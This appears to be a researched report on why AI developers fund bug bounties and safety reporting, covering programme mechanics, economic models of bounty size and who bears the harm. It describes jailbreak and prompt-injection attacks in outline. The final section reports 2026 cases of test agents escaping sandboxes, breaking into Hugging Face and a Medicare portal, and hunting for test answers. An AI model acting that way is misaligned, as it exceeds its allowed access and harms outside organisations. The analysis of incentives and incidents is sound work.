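# Incentives for AI developers to fund bug bounties and external safety reporting

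## How bug bounties and AI safety reporting programmes work

A bug bounty is a standing offer by a software owner to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws in its products. Banks, browser makers and the Pentagon have run them, and large AI developers now do too. They do so mainly because outsiders will find flaws anyway, and some buyers (spyware firms, governments, criminals) pay well for them. A reward gives finders a reason to go to the owner first.

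AI developers have extended bounties to a newer sort of problem, in which the harm comes from what the AI system does, such as a chatbot explaining how to make a weapon. A safety bounty pays for reports of harmful behaviour or misuse of an AI system, whether or not anyone has breached conventional security. Developers pay for some of these reports and reject others.

Many reporting channels pay nothing. A vulnerability disclosure policy is a set of published rules for reporting flaws, without a promise of payment. In September 2020 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered each federal agency to publish one. *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020) requires agencies to list the systems that outsiders may test, explain where to send reports, and commit not to pursue legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to follow the rules. CISA left bounties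 optional, noting that money may attract people who would not otherwise look for flaws but may also attract low-quality reports.

"External safety reporting" covers all the channels, paid and unpaid, through which outsiders tell an AI developer about harmful behaviour of its systems. The unpaid channel is often just an email address or a web form.

### The life of a report

Suppose a researcher suspects that an AI developer's website can expose one customer's saved conversations to another. Before testing this, she reads the programme's scope, which lists the systems and types of flaw for which the developer will accept or pay for reports. The May 2026 rules for Anthropic's security bounty exclude phishing, physical break-ins and attacks that only overload its servers, among other things. Programme rules also limit how she may test. An early version of OpenAI's rules required researchers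 to use only their own accounts and, if they came across other people's data, to stop, report the flaw and delete every copy. She therefore opens two accounts and tries to read the conversations saved in one while logged in to the other.

HackerOne, the largest platform running bounties for software owners, points out that many anti-hacking laws are old and broad enough to catch well-meaning researchers who do this kind of testing. Programmes therefore usually offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. HackerOne gives owners two standard versions. One covers ordinary software and applies to new programmes by default. The other covers AI research, such as attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and the owner has to switch it on. Neither version changes the programme's scope, so a developer can promise not to sue a researcher for defeating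 its model's safeguards and still pay her nothing for the discovery.

Her suspicion is right, and she submits a report through the platform, often HackerOne or its competitor Bugcrowd. The report must let a stranger repeat what she did. Anthropic pays nothing for a flaw that its staff cannot reproduce from the report, and it asks for a working proof of concept, a demonstration that the attack succeeds. It may also close theoretical or false findings from automated scanners or AI systems without a reward.

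The next step is triage, which means checking which incoming reports are real, new and serious. Some owners do this themselves, and others buy it from the platform as an extra. HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works* describes one such service. An automated system assesses whether a report looks valid, typically within 5 to 15 minutes. If its confidence is high enough, it can close the report as a duplicate or as spam without human review. Otherwise the report goes to human analysts, who may exchange messages with the researcher until they understand the flaw, and may also question the owner's staff. If the analysts accept the report, they write the owner a summary of the flaw's impact and the steps to reproduce it.

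A researcher whose report fails at this stage can lose reputation as well as time. HackerOne keeps a reputation score for each researcher. According to its *Report States*, a resolved report adds 7 points, one without a reproducible flaw subtracts 5, and spam subtracts 10. A neutral verdict, "informative", is for reports that contain valid information but call for no action. Owners often use it for submissions outside the scope. They also use it for risks they have decided to accept, so an "informative" report may describe a real flaw.

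The analysts then suggest a severity rating. HackerOne's analysts use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry scale from 0 to 10, and look up the matching award in the owner's published price table. Bugcrowd has its own scale. On both platforms, the owner's team reviews the suggested rating and can change it. Under its early rules, OpenAI had sole discretion over that decision but promised a detailed explanation to anyone whose finding it downgraded.

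The owner sets and pays the reward. Usually only the first person to report a flaw gets anything, and Anthropic pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities that share one underlying cause. Most rewards are modest. About a day after OpenAI's bounty opened, Bugcrowd's figures showed 14 accepted flaws and an average payout of $1,287.50, according to Pringle's *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* (2023). Most of the payments were between $200 and $300, and one of $6,500 pulled up the average. The maximum is much higher now. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) puts OpenAI's largest base award at $100,000.

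The platform can confirm that a flaw exists, and the researcher can suggest a remedy, but only the owner's engineers can change the code. HackerOne advises treating an accepted flaw as live until they do. Once they have a fix, the researcher may test the flaw again, and if the fix fails, the report returns to the queue. If she later finds a way around a fix that passed, she files a new report.

Disclosure is the last step. Under its policy on cataloguing vulnerabilities, OpenAI (2025) asks researchers to keep the details private while its engineers work, treats the report as confidential in return, and agrees a timetable for publication once a fix is in place. The company generally assigns a CVE number, an entry in the public list of known vulnerabilities, to flaws in software it distributes but not to flaws on its own servers. The leak of saved conversations would therefore probably never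 appear on that list.

A researcher who loses patience can publish early. CISA warned agencies that people who get no reply may do this to force a fix, and its directive barred agencies from restricting disclosure beyond asking for a reasonable, limited delay. The directive does not bind private companies. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them to wait for written confirmation first and sets no deadline for giving it.

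### Security flaws and safety flaws

The saved conversations are an example of a security flaw, a defect that lets someone read, change or disable something without authorisation. Security specialists classify the damage as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and both CISA and OpenAI describe vulnerabilities in those terms. A safety flaw is a behaviour of an AI system that can cause harm even when nobody has gained unauthorised access. OpenAI's cataloguing policy excludes safety flaws and directs people who find them to other channels.

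An account takeover is clearly a security problem. An attacker exploits a mistake in the login process to get into somebody else's account. The intruder and victim are identifiable, and there is usually faulty code that an engineer can correct. According to Pringle, OpenAI wanted reports of login and permission problems from the start.

In a prompt injection attack, text planted by a third party makes an AI system act against its user's wishes. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to go through her inbox, where one message contains text planted by an attacker. The assistant could treat that text as an instruction and send her private email to the attacker. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. It let an outsider extract data by sending a single email, without the victim clicking on anything.

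Prompt injection can be classed as either a security flaw or a failure of AI behaviour. When an outsider uses it to read a user's mail, the result is an ordinary breach of confidentiality. But the outsider never logged in as the user. The assistant already had permission to open her mail, and the failure was in how it responded to a stranger's text. Companies classify the problem differently. EchoLeak has a CVE number, like any conventional vulnerability. OpenAI takes reports of this kind through its safety bounty, and Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* put injections that affect other users under abuse. OpenAI's two bounty teams can also pass reports between their programmes, which is probably sensible when the categories are this blurred.

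A universal jailbreak is a single technique that makes a model answer a wide range of requests it is meant to refuse. Someone who finds one might use it to get detailed information about biological weapons from a chatbot, without breaking into anyone's account, disrupting the servers or exposing customer data. This would not count as a security failure by the usual tests, but anyone who acted on the information could harm people who have never heard of the product.

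Many security bounties accept reports from anyone, but bounties for dangerous jailbreaks tend to be invitation-only, with the developer choosing who takes part. In Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), a researcher applies and, if accepted, signs a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic then gives her a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of its latest model with the protective filters in place. Her task is to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets the model to answer the questions. Instead of using a CVSS score, Anthropic grades the model's answers for detail and accuracy against an internal rubric and pays on a sliding scale, up to $35,000. OpenAI (2026) runs a similar private programme for biological risks, also by application and under a non-disclosure agreement.

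The secrecy rules are much stricter than in a security bounty. Participants in Anthropic's programme may not publish a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has dealt with it. Caution makes sense because a published jailbreak may still work on another developer's model. But it means outsiders have to rely on the developer to tell them how many jailbreaks researchers found and how long each one kept working.

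### A short history

Conventional bounties date from about 1995, when Netscape offered rewards for flaws in a test version of its web browser. Google has run a bounty for its web services continuously since November 2010, and the US Department of Defense opened the federal government's first in 2016. AI developers adopted the idea late. When users on Twitter were competing to make Bing's chatbot misbehave, a forum post, *Recommendation: Bug Bounties and Responsible Disclosure for Advanced ML Systems*, urged companies to pay for such discoveries instead of shutting out the people who made them. Its author doubted that this would happen by default, because nobody at the companies gave the idea much priority, though nobody opposed it.

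OpenAI (2023) announced its security bounty on 11 April, with Bugcrowd handling submissions and rewards. The bounty excluded jailbreaks and other problems with model outputs. OpenAI said in its rules that model safety issues were not discrete bugs that engineers could fix directly, and it directed reports of them to a separate form. Anthropic, by contrast, already had an invitation-only bounty for model safety problems, run with HackerOne, before the summer of 2024. That summer, it announced in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* that it would add rewards of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks against a protective system it had not yet released.

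On 25 March 2026, OpenAI opened a public safety bounty alongside its security bounty, to cover abuse and safety risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The new programme excluded jailbreaks, though OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns for jailbreaks that involve particular harms. By then, the security bounty had paid for 409 security flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

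### The question of incentives

It is fairly easy to see why a company would buy the report about saved conversations. The people exposed are its own customers, who can complain, sue or leave, and the company can fix the flaw. It is harder to explain why a company would pay for the universal jailbreak, because the person who uses it may be a satisfied paying customer and the people harmed may have no dealings with the developer. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic do pay for some jailbreaks, in small private programmes and on their own terms, while refusing to pay for many others.

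## How a developer's share of the harm limits what it will pay

A company that fixes a dangerous jailbreak bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Economists call something a "public good" if people can enjoy it without paying for it, and private companies tend to supply less of such things than the public would want. In Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* (2023), Levermore argued that AI safety is a public good, so much of the value of a safety bounty does not go to the organisation that runs it.

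Levermore argued that companies have a profit motive to pay for reports of conventional security flaws, because they can often patch the flaws quickly and see the benefit. Harm from an AI system more often falls on people outside the company and may never appear in its accounts. He doubted that safety bounties would be profitable for developers, and thought that an independent organisation with charitable or public money might have to run them.

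The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point about AI risks in general. Companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, when an AI system produces fake intimate images of real people, the psychological and social harm falls on the victims.

One of Levermore's contacts thought AI companies already had enough reason to reduce misuse, including by running safety bounties, so philanthropists could leave the job to them. Levermore disagreed. His intuition was that companies would do something about catastrophic misuse, but less than society would want, and he compared the problem to leaks from biological laboratories. The private jailbreak bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic fit both views, since the disagreement is about whether developers pay enough.

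In theory, a developer can profit from safety even when it bears none of the accident costs itself. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use the provider's model in a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers and the provider loses nothing directly. But a safer model is worth more to the agencies, so the provider can charge them more for it.

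Tsoy finds that the provider may still invest too little, because the agencies keep part of the gain when they bargain over the fee. The analysis covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks, and it depends on the agencies caring about the accident. Harm to a stranger from somebody else's use of the model doesn't affect the fee unless it leads to fines or lost reputation for the agencies.

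### A simple model

This model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose an AI system has one flaw, which will cause expected harm H if nobody reports it. The developer pays for a fraction s of that harm through lawsuits, lost customers or lower fees. If someone reports the flaw, the developer has a probability f of making a repair that prevents the harm. Each valid report costs the developer T to handle, including the time its staff spend on the worthless reports that arrive with it.

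Finding the flaw costs a researcher between 0 and B, with every amount in that range equally likely. The developer does not know her cost in advance. She does the work if the bounty, b, covers her cost, so the developer receives a report with probability b/B.

A report saves the developer s·f·H on average and costs it T + b. Its expected gain from offering the bounty is

(b/B) × (s·f·H − T − b)

A higher bounty makes a report more likely but leaves the developer with less from each one. The gain is largest when

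b = (s·f·H − T) / 2

If s·f·H is less than T, the developer offers nothing. The division by two arises because the developer must post one price without knowing the researcher's cost. A higher bounty attracts people who would otherwise have stayed away, but the developer also pays more to people who would have reported the flaw for less.

Unlike the developer's calculation, society's includes all of the harm and leaves out the bounty, which is only a transfer from the developer to the researcher. The real costs are the researcher's work and the handling of her report. For society, it is therefore worth her looking for the flaw whenever her cost is below f·H − T. A bounty of exactly that amount would lead her to do so, but it need not exceed B, which is enough to attract everybody.

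The table sets H at $1,000,000 and B at $200,000.

| Developer's share of harm (s) | Fix rate (f) | Handling cost (T) | Developer's bounty | Chance of a report | Society's bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | $10,000 | $130,000 | 65% | $200,000 |
| 0.03 | 0.9 | $10,000 | $8,500 | about 4% | $200,000 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 | $10,000 | $2,500 | about 1% | $200,000 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 | $15,000 | none | 0% | $200,000 |

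Between the first two rows, the developer's share of the harm falls by a factor of 10, but the bounty falls by a factor of 15, because handling a report costs $10,000 whatever the developer's share. That cost is small compared with the expected saving of $270,000 in the first row. In the second row it uses up more than a third of the $27,000 saving, and by the last row it leaves nothing to pay a researcher.

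The developer's profit shrinks even faster than the bounty. At the best bounty, its expected gain per flaw is b²/B, or $84,500 in the first row and about $360 in the second. A developer in the second position would need roughly 500 such flaws to cover one employee costing $180,000 a year. The choice of bounty hardly matters to this developer, but it costs everyone else about $750,000 per flaw, because society would gain only about $38,000 from the developer's $8,500 bounty, compared with $790,000 from the full $200,000.

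With the numbers in the first two rows, the developer would offer the full $200,000 if it bore more than about 46% of the harm, and nothing if it bore less than about 1.1%. The real share, s, is hard to estimate, but it is presumably higher for a leak of customers' conversations than for a jailbreak that someone uses against strangers.

### The race with attackers

The illustration leaves out attackers, although a flaw does little damage until an attacker finds it. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) centers its model of conventional bounties on a race between researchers and attackers. A software company first decides when to release its product and what bounties to offer for severe and non-severe flaws. Expert researchers and attackers then compete to find any severe flaw that remains, and only the first to find it gets anything. A winning researcher receives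 the bounty and some reputation, while a winning attacker gets whatever the flaw is worth to a criminal, for example through ransom or a sale. Less expert researchers look for the non-severe flaws, which attackers ignore.

Researchers and attackers race to find flaws, and each searches harder when the prize is larger or there are fewer rivals. A higher bounty therefore makes researchers search harder, which reduces the chance that an attacker finds a flaw first.

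In simplified notation, the company's expected profit is

R − K·A·L − K·E·p − k·q·v − δ·k·(1 − q)·M

Here R is the value of launching the product. K is the chance that a severe flaw remains at release, A is the chance that an attacker finds it first, and E is the chance that an expert researcher does. L is the company's loss from an attack, and p is the bounty for reporting a severe flaw. The last two terms deal with non-severe flaws. The chance that one remains is k, the researchers' reporting rate is q, and the bounty is v. If no researcher reports the flaw, a user comes across it with probability δ, which costs the company M.

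For non-severe flaws, the best bounty is δM/2, half of what the company expects to lose if researchers miss the flaw. As in the illustration, it is half because the number of reports rises in proportion to the bounty and the company pays any increase on every report.

For severe flaws the formula has to take the attackers into account:

p = ½ [L + (c/a)·W − r] − ½ · c·(m + n)(m + n − 1) / (m·K)

In the formula, n researchers and m attackers search for a flaw, at costs c and a respectively. W is what an attacker expects to make from the flaw, and r is the value of the reputation a researcher gains by reporting it. Each extra dollar of loss to the company raises the best bounty by 50 cents. Each dollar's worth of recognition for researchers lowers it by 50 cents, so public credit can replace some of the cash. The best bounty rises when attackers expect to make more from the flaw, because researchers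 then need a stronger incentive to keep pace. It also rises if AI tools make searching cheaper for attackers than for researchers. The last part of the formula reflects how hard it is to change the outcome of the race to find the flaw, and it lowers the bounty most when a severe flaw probably does not exist.

Gal-Or and colleagues prove that a bug bounty programme raises the company's profit whenever the best bounty for severe flaws is above zero and both sides have some chance of winning the race. The company swaps part of its exposure to a very large loss for a smaller payment that it controls. It also avoids the cost of researchers publishing flaws without warning, because the model assumes everyone in the programme follows its disclosure rules.

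This result is weaker than it sounds, because the proof leaves out the fixed costs of a programme, such as triage staff, legal work and platform fees. Apart from the saving on unplanned disclosure, the extra profit depends on the squares of the two bounties, much as it does in the illustration, so a company whose best bounty is small has little to gain. Gal-Or and colleagues acknowledge that, once fixed costs are included, some companies will do better without a bounty even though the incentives work as intended.

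The model also gives a reason to keep some programmes small. Each additional researcher lowers the others' chances of winning, so they put in less effort. In a private programme, the best number of experts to invite is always lower than the number of attackers. The formula gives about 5 researchers for 10 attackers, and the ratio approaches one half as the numbers grow. Developers who invite only a few people to look for jailbreaks may do so mostly for secrecy, but the effect on effort is another reason to keep the group small.

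For AI safety flaws, the most important term is L, which Gal-Or and colleagues define as the company's loss, including repairs, fines, legal costs, reputational damage and lost future sales. Harm to others counts only if it causes the company one of these losses. In the illustration, L is s·H, the company's share times the total harm. If total harm is $1,000,000 and the company's share falls from 30% to 3%, L drops from $300,000 to $30,000, and the formula cuts the severe bounty by $135,000, other things being equal.

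A company is also less likely to run a paid programme at all when its own loss, L, is low. Attackers' advantage over researchers, measured as W/a − r/c, must fall within a certain range for the company to offer a bounty for severe flaws and for attackers and researchers both to have a chance. The published bounds imply that this range is at most 2L/c wide, so it shrinks to nothing as L approaches zero, however much harm the flaw does to other people. Gal-Or and colleagues describe their analysis as "firm-centric" and leave users' losses to future work.

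### What society gains from a bounty

In *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, Zhou and Hui (2026) do compare the company's choice with what would be best for society. They call the relationship between a company and hackers "coopetition" because the same people may help the company or attack it, depending on what it pays. As in the other models, there is a race to find a flaw, but here the company's own staff also take part.

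Hackers respond to a bounty in three ways. Some look for the flaw only because of the bounty. Some would have attacked the company but take the bounty instead. Others can make so much from the flaw that they attack anyway. Suppose a flaw would cost the company $200,000 and a hacker could sell it to criminals for $50,000. Any bounty between those two figures leaves both the company and the hacker better off. Zhou and Hui call this switch from attacking to reporting "attack diversion", and it can make a bounty worthwhile even for a company whose own staff are better than the hackers at finding flaws.

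The company offers everyone the same reward, so a bounty large enough to persuade a would-be attacker to report a flaw also goes to people who would have reported it for much less, and it encourages more of them to take part. The company may therefore set a bounty too low to persuade some attackers, even though it would lose more from an attack than it would spend on paying them. Uber once paid $100,000 to a hacker who was extorting it over a vulnerability, when the highest reward listed in its public programme was $10,000.

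Zhou and Hui measure social welfare by adding up the losses from attacks and everyone's search costs. The bounty cancels out because it is a transfer. They find that the company never offers more than would be best for society, and may well offer less, even though it suffers the full loss from an attack in their model. The company ignores the benefit to people who earn bounties instead of attacking, and the effort that the remaining attackers no longer waste.

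In the illustration, too, a developer that bears all the harm (s = 1) still offers only half of f·H − T. This doesn't show in the worked example, because half of that amount is already more than the $200,000 needed to attract everyone. Making developers pay for all the harm they cause would therefore usually remove most of the problem, but not necessarily all of it.

Attack diversion can fail completely when most of the harm falls on outsiders. In Zhou and Hui's model, the company will not pay a bounty larger than its own loss. If a flaw would do $1,000,000 of damage and the company would bear only $30,000 of it, the company has no reason to outbid criminals offering $50,000, even though society would gain greatly if it did.

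Zhou and Hui also consider what a government might do about underpayment. A company that is inefficient at finding flaws tends to spend too much on its own search, partly to avoid paying bounties. Subsidising its bounties helps, while fining it for breaches can make the overspending worse. A company that is good at finding flaws tends to search too little, and fining it for breaches encourages it to search more and offer higher bounties. These conclusions assume that the company bears the whole loss. If it bears only a small fraction, it seems much less likely to overspend on in-house search.

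### How much depends on the assumptions

The assumption that costs are evenly spread is probably wrong, because many researchers will work for very little. According to Levermore, HackerOne's surveys repeatedly found that its users cared more about learning new skills than about money, and fewer than 1% of registered accounts had ever earned a cash prize. In 2022, OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest attracted 1,500 entries for 20 prizes of $500 in credits.

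Suppose one researcher in five would report the flaw for free and the others' costs are spread as before. With s at 0.3, the developer cuts its bounty from $130,000 to $105,000 and receives slightly fewer reports. With s at 0.03, it stops offering a bounty, but its chance of getting a report rises from about 4% to 20%. Volunteers make the outcome better for society but weaken the developer's reason to offer money. This might partly explain why developers that refuse to pay for certain safety reports still provide a form for submitting them.

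But the reports people will write for free may not be the most important ones. One researcher told Levermore that none of the contest entries had taught OpenAI's researchers anything valuable, though some added examples of known problems. A universal jailbreak may take weeks of skilled work. If finding one takes at least $20,000 of a researcher's time, no smaller bounty will attract anyone. A developer in the second row of the table would lose money on any bounty above $17,000, so in that case it would run no programme, whereas in the evenly spread version of the model it would run a weak one.

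Zhou and Hui defend treating flaws one at a time on the grounds that security flaws are often specific to one system. This is less true of jailbreaks, which sometimes work on several companies' models. A developer that pays for the discovery of such a jailbreak and shares it is partly protecting its competitors' users, so its own share of the benefit is even smaller.

An attacker may also have many interchangeable flaws to choose from. If ten jailbreaks work equally well, closing one prevents hardly any harm, so even a developer that cared about all the harm would pay little for a single report. Levermore expected individual submissions to do little for safety, and thought their value lay in large collections, from which a developer can learn which kinds of flaw are common. Paying for each flaw separately is a poor way to fund such a collection.

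The fix rate also depends on the developer's share of the harm, because a developer that bears little of the harm has little reason to hurry with a repair. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a software vendor that decides when to release a patch and a public body that decides how long to keep the flaw secret. In the model, the vendor typically takes longer than is best for society, and the public body's best response is to shorten the period of secrecy. If the same is true of AI developers, a low s lowers the bounty both directly and by reducing f. Publishing early is a riskier way of applying pressure when the flaw is a jailbreak that still works.

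The assumption that developers care only about money makes the most difference. Zhou and Hui note that an organisation putting security ahead of profit should welcome as many helpful hackers as it can get, even if paying them costs more than it saves. They suggest this is why the US Department of Defense invited hackers from several platforms to its "Hack the Pentagon" bounty.

Even a much less public-spirited developer would offer a larger bounty. Suppose it bears 3% of the harm and treats each dollar of harm to other people as if it cost the company ten cents. It would then act as though s were about 0.13. In the second row of the table, its bounty would rise from $8,500 to about $52,000, and the chance of a report from 4% to 26%. An outsider who saw only the larger bounty could not tell whether the developer cared about other people or was worried about its reputation, since either would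 raise the offer in the same way.

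## Who bears the harm from security flaws and from AI safety flaws

Security flaws, like AI safety flaws, can harm people other than the company that made the software. Some software companies run their own websites and keep their customers' records there, so a flaw can harm the company directly. Others sell software that people install on their own machines, where a flaw can harm those customers with little direct harm to the company.

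### Conventional flaws

MediSecure, an Australian electronic prescription company that ran its own systems, disclosed a cyberattack in May 2024. It later said the attack had exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people. The scale of the breach eventually forced the company into administration, a form of insolvency, according to a list of Australian hacks in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Its collapse did nothing for the patients whose records had leaked. Few companies lose as much as MediSecure did. Optus, which is on the same list, exposed the data of 9.5 million customers in 2022 and is still Australia's second-largest mobile operator.

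A company's losses also depend on whether it has to refund the victims. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), compare card fraud in the United States and Britain. American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a transaction, unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks mostly got away with insisting that their cash machines were secure, so the customer must be mistaken or lying. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to carelessness among bank staff, who knew that nobody would take complaints seriously. If they are right, bearing little of the harm can lead a company to spend its security budget badly, even if it doesn't cut the budget.

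Software vendors usually bear less of the harm from security flaws than their customers do. Suppose a flaw in an operating system lets criminals into a hospital's computers. The hospital has to restore its systems and answer to its patients, while the vendor writes a patch. Anderson and Moore thought that vendors had succeeded in "dumping most software risks" on other people.

Customers can rarely punish such a vendor by buying from somebody else, because they can rarely tell secure software from insecure software. Anderson and Moore compare this to a town with 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart might offer $1,500, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so the price falls towards $1,000 and only the bad cars sell. Software buyers likewise won't pay extra for security they cannot see, and they reward vendors for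 adding features and getting to market first. Schneier, in *Information Security and Externalities*, concludes that without legal liability a software company has no reason to put security before features. That is a little too strong, since Netscape presumably expected some benefit from its 1995 bounty.

Conventional flaws also hurt people who have no connection with the vendor or its customers. The economist Hal Varian pointed out in 2000 that a typical virus of the time used infected computers to attack the website of a company such as Microsoft. A consumer might spend $20 to protect his own hard disk, but probably not to prevent an attack on somebody else. Moore's *Introducing the Economics of Cybersecurity* describes a network of at least 220,000 infected computers that at its peak sent 60% of the world's spam. It also notes that electricity companies saved money by connecting their control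 systems to the same kind of network as their office computers, although society would bear most of the loss if an attacker caused a blackout.

These shares are hard to estimate, partly because companies hide their losses. Moore notes that banks worry about scaring customers away from online banking, and that other businesses worry about their reputations and share prices. British banks did publish totals for 2009, reporting £440 million for all payment fraud, including £59.7 million for online banking. In an anonymous survey of 800 chief information officers, firms reportedly put their losses from industrial espionage at $4.6 million a year each. Neither figure can be compared with what customers and bystanders lost, so neither gives an estimate of s.

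An AI developer keeps its customers' conversations on its own servers, much as MediSecure stored personal data, and it sells a product that other people use for their own purposes, as a software vendor does.

### From stolen models to hijacked assistants

The table lists six kinds of harm, roughly ordered by the share the developer is likely to bear. The order is a judgement, since nobody seems to have measured these shares.

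| Harm | Who loses | Contract with the developer? | Can anyone trace the harm to the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | The developer, then anyone the thief uses the model against | Not needed for the developer's own loss; later victims have none | The theft, usually; later misuse, rarely |
| Leak of user data | Users, and people they wrote about | Users only | Usually, once someone discovers the leak |
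| Prompt injection against a customer | The customer, and people whose data it holds | Customer only | Sometimes |
| Agent breaking into outside systems | The owner of the system, and its users | Not necessarily | Often only with the developer's own logs |
| Fraud against strangers | The person deceived, or a bank | No | Rarely |
| Biological misuse | Potentially anybody | No | Perhaps, if investigators find the culprit's chats |

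Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A thief who takes them gets for free what the developer may have spent a great deal of money to make, and the developer bears that loss even if nobody sues it. But the thief could also remove the model's safeguards and use it for fraud or something worse, harming people who have no dealings with the developer. The developer's share of the harm from a theft could therefore fall as its models become more dangerous, even though each theft costs it more.

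When saved conversations leak, most users lose little money, and the developer loses no revenue if a user on a free plan leaves. The leak may also expose private information about people who never agreed to the developer's terms, such as an employee whose manager asked a chatbot to help word a dismissal.

Prompt injection can hurt larger customers. The email flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, described earlier, threatened businesses that pay for the product. A business that loses confidential mail through its AI assistant has a contract, a supplier to blame and perhaps a rival product to switch to, but the clients who wrote the emails have none of these. It may also be hard to work out what happened, because the assistant was using access it was supposed to have. If different companies built the assistant and the model inside it, they can blame each other.

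A model's behaviour sometimes harms its developer. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California alleges that OpenAI's agents compromised the company's internal infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If so, OpenAI had a selfish reason to fix a safety flaw.

### Agents that broke into other people's systems

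In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that AI agents (systems that carry out a task by themselves over many steps) had broken into other organisations' systems during the developers' internal tests. No customer was involved to share the blame, so these cases should be among the easiest in which to make a developer pay.

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well the agents could exploit software flaws, and Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for the test's answers. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the activity inside Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected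 with such tests.

Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and alerted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible, according to Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*. Hugging Face also had to carry out its own investigation. It used an open model on its own machines because commercial AI tools could not tell an investigation from an attack and refused to process the attack code, according to Jacobs in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*.

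A victim that knows who harmed it may still decide not to sue. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power, which developers and researchers would use to build defences. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs wrote. Delangue told CNN that talks were going well, and that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for a long legal fight with the largest AI developers, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026).

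Others have sued OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reported on one case in September, which OpenAI called meritless. California's suit, filed on 16 November, seeks changes to OpenAI's practices and the surrender of any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

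California is also seeking $2,500 from each of two named defendants for every violation it can prove. It alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, a small fraction of what Delangue requested. But a court could count violations differently, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models might cost the company much more. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

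The breach of an Australian government website did less damage. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, so it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It broke in and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes a later email in which OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

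OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia about it, using an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email until the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

The incident involved both a security flaw and a safety flaw. The portal let outsiders run instructions on the server without a password, and Services Australia was responsible for fixing that. OpenAI was responsible for fixing the agent's behavior, since it broke in when it could not get the data legitimately. A bounty for flaws in the portal might have prevented this breach, but the agent could have done the same thing to another website.

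OpenAI seems to have received no direct penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that the company is not expected to face consequences. The prime minister called the hack minor but completely unacceptable. Meanwhile, the Australian government had to investigate the breach, set up a taskforce and carry out a rapid review.

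The indirect costs to OpenAI may be larger. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to warn New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). Australia also plans to create an AI regulator that can impose significant penalties.

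After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each case, Anthropic had told a Claude model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic also told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

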